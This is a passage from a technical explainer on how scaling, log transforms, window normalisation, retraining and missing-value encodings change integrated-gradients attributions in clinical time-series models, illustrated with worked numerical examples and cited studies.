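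Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues demonstrated the problem in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*. They trained a three-layer network to classify handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, then made a second network for pixel values from −1 to 0 by changing only the biases in the first layer. The two networks made identical predictions, with an accuracy of 98.3%. With a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients produced different heatmaps for the two networks, because zero is black in the first encoding and white in the second. With a black image as the baseline for both, the heatmaps were the same.

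Kindermans and colleagues also made the black baseline fail by adding a checkerboard pattern to every image and again adjusting the biases to compensate. The checkerboard then appeared in the heatmap, as did a hand-drawn cat when they added that instead. They conclude that a baseline can be reliable for one kind of shift and unreliable for another.

I think the attributions changed because the baseline wasn't converted to match the shifted data. The black baseline image was filled with the lowest pixel value in the shifted data, but the shift turns black into black plus the pattern. Using that as the baseline would have restored the original attributions exactly. The comparison was made by eye, on images, so we can't infer from it how large the effect is elsewhere, but the algebra is the same for any network. Patterned shifts are also normal in clinical data. Subtracting each feature's mean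 takes 80 from heart rate and 1.5 from lactate, so an all-zero baseline can't be converted correctly by filling every cell with the same number.

### Logarithms and clipping

The proof above fails for a logarithm because the derivative of the transform is not constant and so doesn't cancel. As with the square root earlier, attributions can differ even when the baseline is converted correctly. A constructed example is $F = x_1 x_2$, with a baseline of $(1, 1)$ and an input of $(100, 2)$. The output rises by 199.

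| Path | Halfway point | Attribution, $x_1$ | Attribution, $x_2$ | Share of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight in raw values | (50.5, 1.5) | 148.5 | 50.5 | 25% |
| Straight in logarithms | (10, 1.41) | 173.0 | 26.0 | 13% |

On the raw path, the attribution of $x_2$ is its change of 1 times the average value of $x_1$, which is 50.5. In logarithms, the function is $e^{u_1 + u_2}$, whose derivatives with respect to $u_1$ and $u_2$ are equal everywhere, so the total attribution splits in proportion to the distances $\ln 100$ and $\ln 2$. For most of this path $x_1$ stays small, so the rise in $x_2$ is multiplied by smaller values.

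The base of the logarithm and the units don't matter, because changing either one only applies an affine map to the logarithm. The units do matter for $\log(1 + x)$, which many people use because it accepts zeros. In the same example, it gives $x_2$ a share of 14%. Measuring both features in units a hundred times larger makes the values a hundred times smaller and raises the share to 23%. For small values $\log(1 + x)$ is nearly linear, so its path approaches the raw one.

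Clipping extreme values is also non-affine. Suppose $x_1$ rises from 0 to 4 but the preprocessing caps it at 1, while $x_2$ rises from 0 to 1, and the model multiplies the two. On a straight path in the clipped values, each feature gets an attribution of 1/2. On a straight path in the raw values, $x_1$ reaches its cap a quarter of the way along and its gradient is zero after that, so it gets 1/8 and $x_2$ gets 7/8.

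The analyst can choose between these paths without retraining the model. Applying integrated gradients to the network alone gives a straight path in the transformed values. Treating the transform as the first step of the model, and interpolating before it, gives a straight path in the raw values. For a laboratory test that ranges over several powers of ten, I would usually take the path in logarithms, because a network trained on logarithms has probably had more examples near 10 than near 50. But in this example, that choice halves one feature's share.

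Taking logarithms before z-scoring also changes what a zero baseline represents, from the ordinary mean of the raw values to their geometric mean. If half the patients have a value of 1 and half have 100, the baseline changes from 50.5 to 10.

### Normalising each window inside the model

Some sequence models rescale every window, meaning the stretch of readings they process at once, by that window's own mean and standard deviation. For one feature, the reading $x_t$ becomes

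$$z_t = \frac{x_t - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}} ,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the window, and $\varepsilon$ is a small stabilising constant that prevents division by zero. LayerNorm, a standard component of transformers, applies the same formula to the numbers that represent a single token.

This step cancels most of the scaling that integrated gradients applies along the path. With a baseline of zeros, the point at $\alpha$ is the window multiplied by $\alpha$. Its standard deviation is also multiplied by $\alpha$, so dividing by it removes the change. *Power law graph attention* (2026) shows that, in LayerNorm, multiplying the input by $c$ has exactly the same effect as dividing $\varepsilon$ by $c^2$. With a variance of 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.00001$, the normalised readings reach 95% of their final size at $\alpha = 0.01$ and 99% at $\alpha = 0.02$.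 Ordinary saturation is much more gradual. When Sundararajan and colleagues brightened an image from black, the deepest layer they plotted in the classifier came close to its final pattern only at about $\alpha = 0.6$.

With 50 steps, the first gradient comes from $\alpha = 0.02$, when the change is nearly over. If the output is a weighted sum of the normalised readings (a linear read-out), the sum recovers this fraction of the output difference:

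$$\frac{1}{50} \sum_{k=1}^{50} \frac{\varepsilon}{\big((k/50)^2 + \varepsilon\big)^{3/2}} \approx 0.03 .$$

A result in *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) explains why it is so small. If you multiply each input of LayerNorm by its gradient and add up the products, the total is only $\varepsilon / (\varepsilon + \sigma^2)$ of the corresponding total at the output. At the first step the window's variance $\sigma^2$ is 0.0004, so the fraction is 2.4%, and the other 49 steps together add about half a percentage point. *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) proves that the total of the products vanishes as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, so any sum with a fixed number of steps vanishes too.

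This shows up immediately in the completeness gap, because 97% of the output difference is missing. An analyst who first rescales the attributions to add up to 100% will not see the gap. Adding steps closes it only slowly. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) uses 20 to 1,000 steps as its reference range for transformers. In this example, 300 steps recover about half of the difference, 1,000 recover 84%, and more than 3,000 are needed to come within 5%.

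However, closing the gap does not make the individual attributions trustworthy. In a constructed example, the window is $(1, 1, -1, -1)$, which has a variance of 1, and the model outputs the normalised first reading. The output is 1 for this window and 0 for the baseline of zeros.

| Calculation | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 steps, $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$ | 2.25 | −2.23 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
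| Exact integral, $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$ | 3.47 | −2.97 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Exact integral, $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$ | 5.20 | −4.70 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Standard deviation held fixed | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Normalised readings as the input | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The attributions in the second and third rows are both exact and complete, but they differ by more than half because of $\varepsilon$, a constant that barely affects the prediction. Making the window ten times smaller hardly changes the output but makes the gradients ten times larger. Each tenfold shrinkage towards zero therefore adds about the same amount to reading 1's attribution and subtracts it from reading 2's. These changes cancel in the total, and $\varepsilon$ determines how small the window gets before they stop.

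Replacing zeros with the population mean doesn't solve the problem if the mean is the same at every time step. A baseline of 80 at every step also has zero variance, so the path starts from the same singular point.

One solution is to hold the standard deviation fixed at its value for the actual window, as in the fourth row. The normalisation is then linear. Reading 1 receives attribution for its direct effect, and every reading receives some positive or negative attribution for its effect on the mean. Ali and colleagues and Mehri and colleagues both treat the denominator as a constant when they compute gradients, though for methods that use the gradient at the actual input. Their usual implementation, a "detach" command, can cause errors with integrated gradients. Inside the loop over steps, it would fix the standard deviation at its value for each *interpolated* window instead, and in this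 example the 50-step total would be about 4.5 times the output difference.

Holding the denominator fixed leaves a real effect out of the attributions: a spike in one reading increases the standard deviation and so shrinks all the others. The evidence that holding it fixed helps comes mostly from other attribution methods. Mehri and colleagues tested methods by removing the highest-ranked parts of images and averaged the scores over four datasets. Higher scores are better, and random rankings scored 26.9. Integrated gradients scored 36.6, and a single gradient times the input scored 37.0. Their correction raised the single-gradient score only to 38.1, but it raised the score of another method, which also uses the gradients inside the network, from 48.1 to 62.8. The correction also changes the gradients of attention and activation functions, so these gains can't be credited to normalisation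 alone.

Another solution is to normalise the window first and attribute the output to the normalised readings, as in the last row. Zero then represents the window's average. *Faithful and Interpretable Explanations for Complex Ensemble Time Series Forecasts* (2025) recommends this kind of scaling for SHAP, a related attribution method, when the series have very different magnitudes. It notes that the explanation then concerns deviations from each series' baseline. For a patient whose heart rate is 140 all day, such an explanation leaves out the 140. This omission is accurate if the model discards the level anyway, but a doctor may not expect it.

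*Explanation Space* (2024) objects that zero no longer represents the absence of a signal after this normalisation. It therefore shifts the series so that its lowest value is zero, and stores the shift in an extra time step so that the model can still recover its usual input. This suits a recording in which the lowest value means silence, but a patient's lowest heart rate of the day doesn't mean that anything was absent.

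A real window can also be the baseline. Halfway between two unrelated windows, each with variance 1, the variance is about 0.5, so it stays well above zero along the path and ordinary integrated gradients works. I would try this first if a real record also suits the question.

Some models with a normalisation step have less of this problem. Some forecasting models multiply by the standard deviation and add the mean back at the end, so the output grows steadily along the path. In transformers, other components preserve some dependence on scale. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) found that a model made only of attention and LayerNorm easily learned to make its output independent of the input's scale, except for an error caused by the bias in the input layer. In a full transformer, residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, also carry information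 about scale. The trained model partly suppressed this information by making the attention outputs larger than the values they were added to. How flat the output is along the path therefore depends on the trained weights, and plotting the output against $\alpha$ for a few records is a quick way to check.

### Retraining on rescaled inputs

Teams usually choose a scaling before they train the model, so a different scaling also leads to different weights. Suppose a record contains the heart rate twice, in beats per minute from an electrocardiogram and in beats per second from a pulse oximeter. The two always agree, so the model can split the effect of 0.02 per beat per minute between them in any proportion, as with the equal hourly readings earlier.

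Training with a small penalty on squared weights favours the input that needs the smaller weight. A weight on beats per second has to be 60 times larger than one on beats per minute to have the same effect, so its penalty is 3,600 times larger, and the model relies almost entirely on the electrocardiogram. After z-scoring, the two inputs are identical and the model uses them equally. For a patient at 110 beats per minute and a baseline of 80, the electrocardiogram's attribution falls from about 0.6 to 0.3 and the other input's rises from about 0 to 0.3, even though the predictions stay the same and the analyst has converted the baseline correctly.

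The effect remains without the penalty. Plain gradient descent from zero weights changes each weight in proportion to the size of its input, which leads to the same division. Adam, a popular optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, changes both weights by nearly equal amounts, so the oximeter gets about 1.6% in the unscaled version. Hidden layers make this arithmetic less exact, but penalties and step sizes affect a network's first layer in the same way.

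Scaling can also determine which features are easy for a model to use. If a single minimum and maximum were used for the whole table, heart rates from 40 to 180 would cover 78% of the unit interval and lactates from 0.5 to 10 only 5%. *Be Wary of Your Time Series Preprocessing* (2026) derives bounds on the expressivity of time-series transformers, roughly their ability to tell inputs apart, and the bounds differ between scaling each channel separately and scaling all channels together. It suggests scaling them together only when the dominant channel is more important. Scaling can also change accuracy. *Deep Adaptive Input Normalization for Time Series Forecasting* (2019) trained three kinds of network under several normalisations and found that normalising each series separately, with a layer designed for use inside networks, beat z-scoring.

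An analyst can separate the effect of units from the effect of retraining by building the scaling into the first layer. For a network trained on z-scores, the analyst divides each first-layer weight by the feature's standard deviation and adjusts the biases for the means. The new network takes raw values and computes the same function. Its attributions must match the original ones if the baseline is also converted to clinical units. A mismatch means that there is a bug or that the baseline was not converted. Any difference that appears after retraining on raw values comes from a change in the learned function, and some of it would appear with a new random seed alone.

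### Simulations with three scalings

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, tested scaling and retraining together. They generated data with 12 independent, normally distributed features whose effects add up, and trained networks on unscaled, z-scored and max-abs-scaled versions of the data. They used linear, piecewise linear and discontinuous effects and repeated each setting 200 times. For each feature, they measured the correlation between its attributions and its true effects over 1,000 test records.

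Scaling hardly affected accuracy. The share of variance explained was 0.91 to 0.92 for linear effects, 0.74 to 0.75 for piecewise linear ones and 0.57 to 0.60 for discontinuous ones. When the baseline was zero, scaling did affect the attributions. Without scaling, or with max-abs scaling, the correlations became lower and less stable as the effects became more complicated. When the baseline was the feature means, the correlations were high regardless of scaling.

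Koenen and Wright suggest that zero stops being a neutral reference when the data aren't centred on it, but that can't be the whole explanation for integrated gradients. If a network had learned the additive function perfectly, changing the baseline would shift all of a feature's attributions by the same constant, which wouldn't affect the correlation. The lower correlations must come from the network departing from the true function along the path from zero, or from errors in the 50-step sum. The mean therefore seems to be the better baseline here partly because the network is more accurate around it.

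For the same reason, the simulations cannot detect the most common effect of scaling. In the risk score, the attributions for heart rate correlate perfectly with its true effect whether this patient's attribution is 2.2, 0.6 or 1.4. The simulations also barely test the effect of units, because all the features had nearly equal variances. Only z-scoring changed the baseline, since max-abs scaling leaves zero in place. Hospital sequences have many correlated features and interactions, but Koenen and Wright point out that their simulations had neither and used dense networks on tabular data.

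Later work on time series has mostly varied other choices. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) compares ways of segmenting a series and of choosing the background, SHAP's counterpart to the baseline, and finds that the best segmentation depends on the background. It also reports a benefit from "normalisation", but this means spreading a segment's attribution over its time points, not scaling the inputs. No one seems to have run a test like Koenen and Wright's on recurrent networks or transformers, with correlated readings and a measure that registers shifts.

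## Encoding missing values

A network needs a number in every cell of its input table, even for hours when nobody took a measurement. In *Continuous imputation of blood gas and metabolic panel laboratory values*, Mamandipoor, Krause and colleagues (2026) found lactate readings in only 3.58% of the hours in a large set of intensive-care records. The other 96.42% of the lactate cells need a placeholder, which integrated gradients treats like a real measurement.

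### Ways to fill an empty cell

In a constructed example, a laboratory measures a patient's lactate at hour 2 and again at hour 5, with results of 4 and 3. With a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1, the z-scores are 2.5 and 1.5. The network could receive any of these versions:

| Encoding | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 | Hour 5 | Hour 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training mean | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
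| Constant of −5 | −5 | 2.5 | −5 | −5 | 1.5 | −5 |
| Last value carried forward | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Missingness indicator (extra input) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Z-scoring maps the training mean to 0. Zeros written into the raw data before z-scoring instead become −1.5 for lactate and −4 for heart rate.

An out-of-range constant is supposed to be a number that no real reading can take. People often use −1 for laboratory tests. This works for raw lactate but not for base excess, where −1 is an ordinary result. After z-scoring, −1 is also an ordinary lactate value, equal to 0.5 in the original units.

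Carrying the last value forward assumes that nothing has changed since the last test. When there is no earlier value, as in hour 1 above, *A Statistical Approach for Modeling Irregular Multivariate Time Series with Missing Observations* (2026) uses the training mean. Carrying forward gives hours 2, 3 and 4 the result of a single blood test, but each hour has its own attribution, so a sum over time can count that test three times. The paper also tries drawing a straight line between neighbouring measurements, which would put 2.17 and 1.83 into hours 3 and 4. Those values depend on the hour 5 result, so a live forecast at hour 3 couldn't use them.

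A second model can also estimate the missing values. In *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026) used one transformer to estimate missing values and another to predict complications. Only 43.1% of the entries in their data were measured, ranging from 86% for creatinine to about 12% for some blood-cell measures. In such data, attributions for creatinine are mostly assigned to measured values, while those for the rarer tests are mostly assigned to the first model's estimates.

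Models that turn each entry into an embedding can use a learned token for "missing", much like the mask token discussed earlier as a baseline. A record can also list only the measurements taken, without placeholders. A missing test then has no entry, so it can't receive an attribution even if its absence affects the prediction. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) notes that several explanation methods for time series assume dense, regular sampling and need adapting to such lists.

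A missingness indicator supplements any of these encodings. It is a separate input that marks whether the value channel holds a reading or a placeholder.

### Padding added to short records

Networks usually process records in batches of equal length, so shorter records are padded with extra time steps at the end. An empty lactate cell at hour 3 means the patient was in the unit but had no lactate test, while a padded hour 9 means the record had already ended. If missing values and padding are both encoded as 0, the network can't distinguish a patient who left after eight hours from one who stayed another four hours without being measured.

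The safest approach is to give the network the length of each record and make it skip the padding. Changing the padding value should then leave the output unchanged. If it doesn't, the padding is entering the calculation. This can easily happen in a bidirectional recurrent network, because one of its two passes starts at the end of the table, where the padding is.

The baseline should have the same padding as the input. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* keeps the padding tokens in its text baseline so that their attributions stay at zero. However, those zeros come from the formula and don't prove that the model ignores padding. A model that averages over all 12 steps, including padding, gives a lower average for a short record, but the padding still gets no attribution.

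Using another patient's record as the baseline can cause problems when the two records differ in length. If the patient's record lasts eight hours and the baseline lasts twelve, the integration path for hours 9 to 12 runs from the baseline patient's heart rate to padding. Those hours can get large attributions even though the patient has no data for them. Choosing a baseline of the same length avoids this, as does cutting both records to the shorter length.

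### Why a missing value can predict the outcome

Doctors order tests for a reason, so if nobody measured a patient's lactate, perhaps nobody suspected shock. That is some evidence that the patient is doing well.

Statisticians call data *missing completely at random* if the gaps have nothing to do with the patient, and *missing at random* if the recorded data fully explain the gaps. If the gaps also depend on the unrecorded values, the data are *missing not at random*. Singh, Sato and Ohkuma (2021), in *On Missingness Features in Machine Learning Models for Critical Care*, say that researchers generally classify health records as missing not at random.

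Sicker patients have fuller records. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care. Those whom anaesthetists rated severely ill (class 4) had laboratory results on 5.05 times as many days as healthy patients (class 1).

Ordering a laboratory test can be informative whatever the result. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 272 common tests in 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals and found that the presence of an order was associated with three-year survival. The time of day when blood is drawn can also be informative. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, a review, explains that hospitals routinely draw blood in the early morning so that results are ready for the ward round. A sample from another time of day may mean that someone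 was worried about the patient, and in some cases the timing predicts death better than the result does.

Singh and colleagues trained recurrent networks on zero-filled hospital records, with and without an indicator for each feature showing whether its value was missing. The indicators raised average precision from 0.173 to 0.368 for a length-of-stay label, but only from 0.493 to 0.511 for death in hospital. They also helped slightly with deciding, from a whole record, whether a patient at a different hospital had developed sepsis.

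Missing-value indicators did not help when the network had to predict sepsis every hour from the data so far. The network with indicators detected some cases earlier but also raised more false alarms, and the network without them scored 0.9% higher on AUROC, a standard measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk. Singh and colleagues also describe a 2019 sepsis competition in which scores dropped substantially at a hospital whose data the entrants had no access to. The drop was larger for models with elaborate missingness features than for those with simple indicators or none. An indicator's attribution therefore partly reflects one hospital's habits.

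Tests done shortly before a diagnosis raise a related problem, because they may be part of the investigation that led to it. Lübberstedt and colleagues checked for this by leaving out diagnoses recorded within 90 days of the last laboratory value. AUROC fell by 0.062 for bacterial infections and hardly at all for death. The fall doesn't measure the effect of test ordering alone, because results probably also become more abnormal as a diagnosis approaches.

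### One missing lactate with three placeholders

A linear model shows how the placeholder affects attributions. Let $v$ be the value channel, which holds the standardised lactate if there is a measurement and the placeholder $p$ if there isn't. Let $m$ be the missingness indicator. The lactate part of the risk score is

$$F = 0.5\,v + \gamma m .$$

Suppose that, in the training data, patients without a lactate measurement have a risk score 0.3 lower than patients with an average lactate. To fit this, the weight $\gamma$ on the indicator must make up for whatever the placeholder adds:

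$$0.5\,p + \gamma = -0.3, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \gamma = -0.3 - 0.5\,p .$$

Every placeholder therefore leads to the same predictions for every patient. With "observed, average" as the baseline ($v = 0$ and $m = 0$), the attribution for a missing lactate is $0.5\,p$ for the value channel and $\gamma$ for the indicator:

| Placeholder | Value channel | Indicator | Signed total | Total of absolute values |
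|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| −1 | −0.5 | +0.2 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| −5 | −2.5 | +2.2 | −0.3 | 4.7 |

The signed total is always −0.3, which is the actual effect of the missing test. The total of absolute values is over 15 times larger with a placeholder of −5 than with 0. An analyst who ranks inputs by absolute attribution could put lactate first because of a placeholder someone chose while cleaning the data. A measured lactate of 4 gets an attribution of 1.25, half the size of the −2.5 that the value channel gets for a patient with no lactate reading.

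Even the sign of the indicator's attribution depends on the arbitrary choice of placeholder. With a placeholder of −1, the attribution suggests that a missing test raises the risk, although a missing test lowers it. With a placeholder of −0.6, the attribution is exactly zero, so the indicator looks unused. The sum of the absolute attributions stays at 0.3 for placeholders between −0.6 and 0, and grows by 1 for every unit the placeholder moves outside that range.

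Affine scale invariance doesn't prevent this, because a new placeholder changes the value channel only where the reading is missing. Adding $c$ to the placeholder turns $v$ into $v + cm$, which mixes two inputs, whereas the invariance applies to rescaling each input separately. But the sum for the two inputs is safe, even in a nonlinear network. Let $G$ be the network for the new placeholder, with $G(v + cm, m) = F(v, m)$. Write $\Delta v$ and $\Delta m$ for the distances from the baseline, and subscripts for partial derivatives. By the chain rule, $F_v = G_v$ and $F_m = c\,G_v + G_m$, so

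$$\Delta v\, F_v + \Delta m\, F_m = (\Delta v + c\,\Delta m)\, G_v + \Delta m\, G_m .$$

The left side is the pair's combined contribution at a point on the old path, and the right side is their combined contribution at the corresponding point on the new path. The change also keeps straight paths straight, so the integrals are equal. Analysts should therefore add the attributions of the value channel and its indicator before taking absolute values. A retrained network may still give a different sum, because it only has to match the old one on the data.

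If the baseline is "lactate missing", the same arbitrary split appears for patients with a measurement. For a lactate of 4, a placeholder of 0 results in attributions of 1.25 to the value channel and 0.3 to the indicator. With a placeholder of −5, the attributions are 3.75 and −2.2.

An all-zero baseline can easily end up representing a patient whom nobody has measured. This happens with the coding Singh and colleagues used, 1 for a measured value and 0 for a missing one, if the placeholder for missing values is also 0. Standardising the indicators also changes what the baseline represents, because zero then stands for the average rate of missingness. If 96.42% of lactate entries are missing, the baseline is a patient whose lactate is "96.42% missing". With a placeholder of 0, the indicator's attribution is then −0.01 instead of −0.3 for a missing entry, and +0.29 for a measured one.

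### When the placeholder equals the baseline

Integrated gradients gives an attribution of exactly zero to any value that equals the baseline, including a placeholder for a missing value. Mean filling after z-scoring puts a 0 in every empty cell, so with an all-zero baseline, over 96% of the lactate entries in the intensive-care records would get zero attribution.

When missing values and the baseline are both set to 0, integrated gradients misattributes the effect of missingness unless the model has a separate input indicating which values are missing. The network can learn to recognise the placeholder even without this indicator, since real readings are hardly ever exactly average, let alone for several hours in a row. In a constructed example, the network's output rises by 0.5 per standard deviation of lactate but has a narrow dip of 0.3 at exactly 0. A patient with no lactate measurement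 loses 0.3 from the score because of the dip, yet lactate gets an attribution of zero because its value equals the baseline. If the model has an indicator, the indicator can receive the −0.3.

The baseline also has a lactate of 0, so the network treats it as a patient without a measurement and gives it the lower score. Any patient with a real reading is then compared with that score. A patient one standard deviation above average gets 0.8 for lactate, of which 0.5 is for the high reading and 0.3 is for having a reading at all. Completeness holds exactly for both patients. (If the dip is narrower than one integration step, the sum may miss it, and the completeness gap for the second patient will be about 0.3.)

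The zeros also distort averages across patients. Suppose heart rate has a coefficient of 0.1 and a reading every hour, while lactate has a coefficient of 0.5 and readings in 3.58% of hours. If both follow a standard normal distribution, the average absolute attribution over all hours is 0.08 for heart rate and 0.014 for lactate. This makes heart rate look more than five times as important, even though the average absolute attribution per reading is five times larger for lactate. It helps to report the average over measured entries separately, along with how often each variable is measured.

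### When an out-of-range placeholder has no indicator

Using a placeholder of −5 instead avoids the zeros, but without an indicator the path passes through values that never occur in the data. If the lowest recorded lactate is 0.5, which becomes −1 after z-scoring, the path from 0 to −5 leaves the range of real readings after a fifth of its length. The rest of the path covers lactates from 0.5 down to −3.5, most of which are impossible because they are negative.

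If the effects of lactate and the other inputs simply add up, the gap does no harm, because lactate's attribution depends only on the output at the two ends. But suppose the network multiplies heart rate by a factor that depends on lactate. For real readings the factor is $1 + 0.5v$, and for the placeholder of −5 it is 1. The patient's lactate is missing, and their heart rate is one standard deviation above the mean. The score is 1 for this patient and 0 for an average one. No record constrains the factor between −1 and −5, so it could behave in any of these ways:

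| Factor between −1 and −5 | Attribution, heart rate | Attribution, lactate |
|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily from 0.5 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Stays at 0.5 until just before −5 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Keeps falling until just before −5 | −0.25 | 1.25 |

Heart rate's attribution is the average of the factor along the path. Its sign depends on how the network behaves in the gap, even though all three networks make the same prediction for every real patient. The placeholder for lactate has therefore changed the attribution of heart rate, which has no missing values.

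An indicator with a placeholder of 0 removes the impossible lactate values, but the path is still not entirely realistic. The indicator passes through values like 0.5, although a lactate value is either missing or present. Learned tokens have the same weakness as the mask tokens discussed earlier, because the path blends embeddings. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* avoids such blends in its faithfulness tests by either keeping an event or replacing it completely. This makes the tests more realistic, but they can't show whether gradients at the intermediate points were reliable.

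### Two ways of filling laboratory values in intensive care

Mamandipoor and colleagues applied integrated gradients to two bidirectional LSTMs that differed only in how they filled in missing laboratory values. Both networks used data from the first 12 hours of an intensive-care stay to predict whether the patient would later need renal replacement therapy, such as dialysis.

One network received the last laboratory value carried forward, while the other received hourly estimates. Eighteen separate models, one for each laboratory variable, produced these estimates from vital signs, medication, ventilator settings and other records. A Kalman filter, which weights each source by its reliability, then combined the estimates with the real measurements and kept the result close to the measurements.

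The estimates raised AUROC from 0.923 to 0.951 on held-out patients from before 2020, and from 0.878 to 0.944 on patients from 2020 to 2022. Mamandipoor and colleagues gave an all-zero sequence as their example of a baseline for the attributions. They summed each feature's attributions over the 12 hours, took the absolute value for each patient and averaged over patients. Several estimated laboratory variables were consistently influential, including anion gap, creatinine, ionised calcium and haemoglobin.

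Any difference between the two sets of attributions may not be due to the filled values alone, because the large gain in AUROC suggests that the networks also learned substantially different functions. Seed variation could also account for part of it, since there is only one network for each filling method.

The estimates also carry information from other features. In a constructed example that uses the earlier risk score, a patient has a heart rate of 110 and no lactate measurement. A second model estimates lactate as 1.5 plus 0.05 for every beat per minute above 80, which gives 3. Relative to the population mean, heart rate gets an attribution of 0.6 and lactate gets 0.75, even though the lactate estimate was calculated only from heart rate. Attributing through the second model as well would give heart rate the full 1.35. Mamandipoor and colleagues made their estimates with boosted decision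 trees, which have no useful gradients, so integrated gradients can't be extended through them directly. Part of a large attribution for estimated creatinine may therefore belong to the other records used to estimate it.

Comparing attributions only at hours with a real measurement would help, because both networks receive nearly the same value there. The remaining differences would mostly come from the learned functions, although the filled values at other hours still affect the gradients.

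### Experiments with Shapley values

The most direct test of how imputation (filling in missing values) affects attributions is in *Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), which uses Shapley values rather than integrated gradients. Shapley values average the effect of adding a feature over many combinations of the others. Vo and colleagues randomly removed between 20% and 80% of the values from four complete datasets, filled the gaps in six ways, and measured how far the resulting Shapley values were from those of a model fitted to the complete data. They also included XGBoost, a decision-tree method that accepts missing values directly.

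These are the mean squared errors for a dataset of California house prices, with lower values being better:

| Method | Prediction error, 20% missing | Shapley error, 20% missing | Prediction error, 80% missing | Shapley error, 80% missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training mean | 0.254 | 0.175 | 0.243 | 0.136 |
| missForest | 0.174 | 0.061 | 0.233 | 0.098 |
| DIMV | 0.239 | 0.054 | 0.260 | 0.073 |
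| XGBoost, no filling | 0.223 | 0.354 | 0.231 | 0.346 |

MissForest estimates missing values with random forests, and DIMV uses a formula for normally distributed data. With 20% of the values missing, missForest gave the best predictions, but DIMV preserved the Shapley values best. With 80% missing, XGBoost predicted best but had by far the largest Shapley error. In both cases, choosing an encoding by accuracy alone would have meant using the wrong method for explanation. On images of handwritten digits, however, missForest filled in the missing pixels most accurately and also preserved the Shapley values best at every rate of missingness.

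XGBoost's large error may exaggerate the effect of leaving missing values unfilled. The paper describes its ground truth as a linear regression on the complete data, so the error also includes the difference between a linear model and a set of trees.

Vo and colleagues also prove that, in a linear regression with one feature, every mean-filled entry has a Shapley value of zero. Integrated gradients also gives zero in that model when the baseline is the mean. Vo and colleagues add that gaps in the training data can increase the attributions of the remaining entries by changing the slope. But a mean-filled point does not affect the slope in this model, so the slope equals the one fitted to the measured records alone. Random gaps make that slope noisier without systematically raising it.

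These experiments support the claim that imputation can change attributions, but the size of the changes may not carry over to hospital sequences. None of the datasets was a time series, and the gaps were random by design, so the models could learn nothing from which values were missing.

### Importance in an Alzheimer's model

In *Imputation-free transformer learning enables robust Alzheimer's disease prediction and calibrated uncertainty quantification*, Schneuwly Diaz, Baghirova and colleagues (2026) train a transformer without filling in missing values. The model represents each missing value with a special token and excludes that token from attention. The data are single visits rather than sequences, and the importance scores come from permutation rather than integrated gradients. Permutation shuffles one feature's values among patients and measures how much the predictions worsen.

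Shuffling also moves the missing tokens. Schneuwly Diaz and colleagues say that the scores for partly observed features therefore reflect both the size of the values and the pattern of missingness. In their main dataset, 70.1% of the spinal-fluid markers are missing. If a shuffled test set has the same rate, a rough calculation shows that about 42% of patients switch between having a value and not having one, while only 9% swap one real value for another.

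The effect also matters for comparisons between cohorts. Spinal-fluid markers were entirely missing in both external cohorts, and education was missing in one of them. Shuffling a column of identical tokens changes nothing, so these features get zero importance there. Education ranked among the top 30 features in the main cohort, but it could not appear on the list of features important in all three. Readers therefore can't infer from a feature's absence from that list whether the model relies on it when it is available.

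Completely excluding missing markers from attention, instead of imputing them, wouldn't solve the problem for integrated gradients either. The output doesn't depend on an excluded token's embedding, so the gradient and the attribution are both zero. But a missing marker can still change the prediction, because the transformer then works with fewer tokens.

### Choosing and testing an encoding

For a network that takes a table of continuous measurements, a sensible starting point is to z-score with statistics from measured values only, use a placeholder of 0 and add an indicator that is 1 for missing. This is the first row of the lactate table, where the value channel gets nothing and the indicator gets the full effect. These steps can test that choice or any other:

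1. Count how often each feature is missing, by hospital and by outcome, after removing the padding. If the rates differ a lot between hospitals, train a version without indicators too and compare both at a hospital that contributed no training data. Leaving out the indicators may not be enough to hide missingness, because a network can learn to recognise placeholders.

2. Write the baseline in words, including whether each value is observed or missing, and check that the stored numbers match. "Observed, average" needs a 0 in every value channel and the code for "observed" in every indicator. Don't standardise the indicators unless the baseline goes through the same conversion.

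3. For records with a missing value, switch that entry to "observed, average" and see how much the output changes. In the linear example, the score rises by 0.3, which matches the pair's attribution of −0.3 with the sign reversed. Interactions can cause differences in a network, but a large change next to an attribution of zero is a warning that the baseline is hiding the effect.

4. If there is no indicator, move the placeholder slightly, for example from 0 to 0.05. A jump in the output means that the network has learned to recognise the exact value. For an out-of-range placeholder, plot the output along the path and look for sudden changes where there are no real readings.

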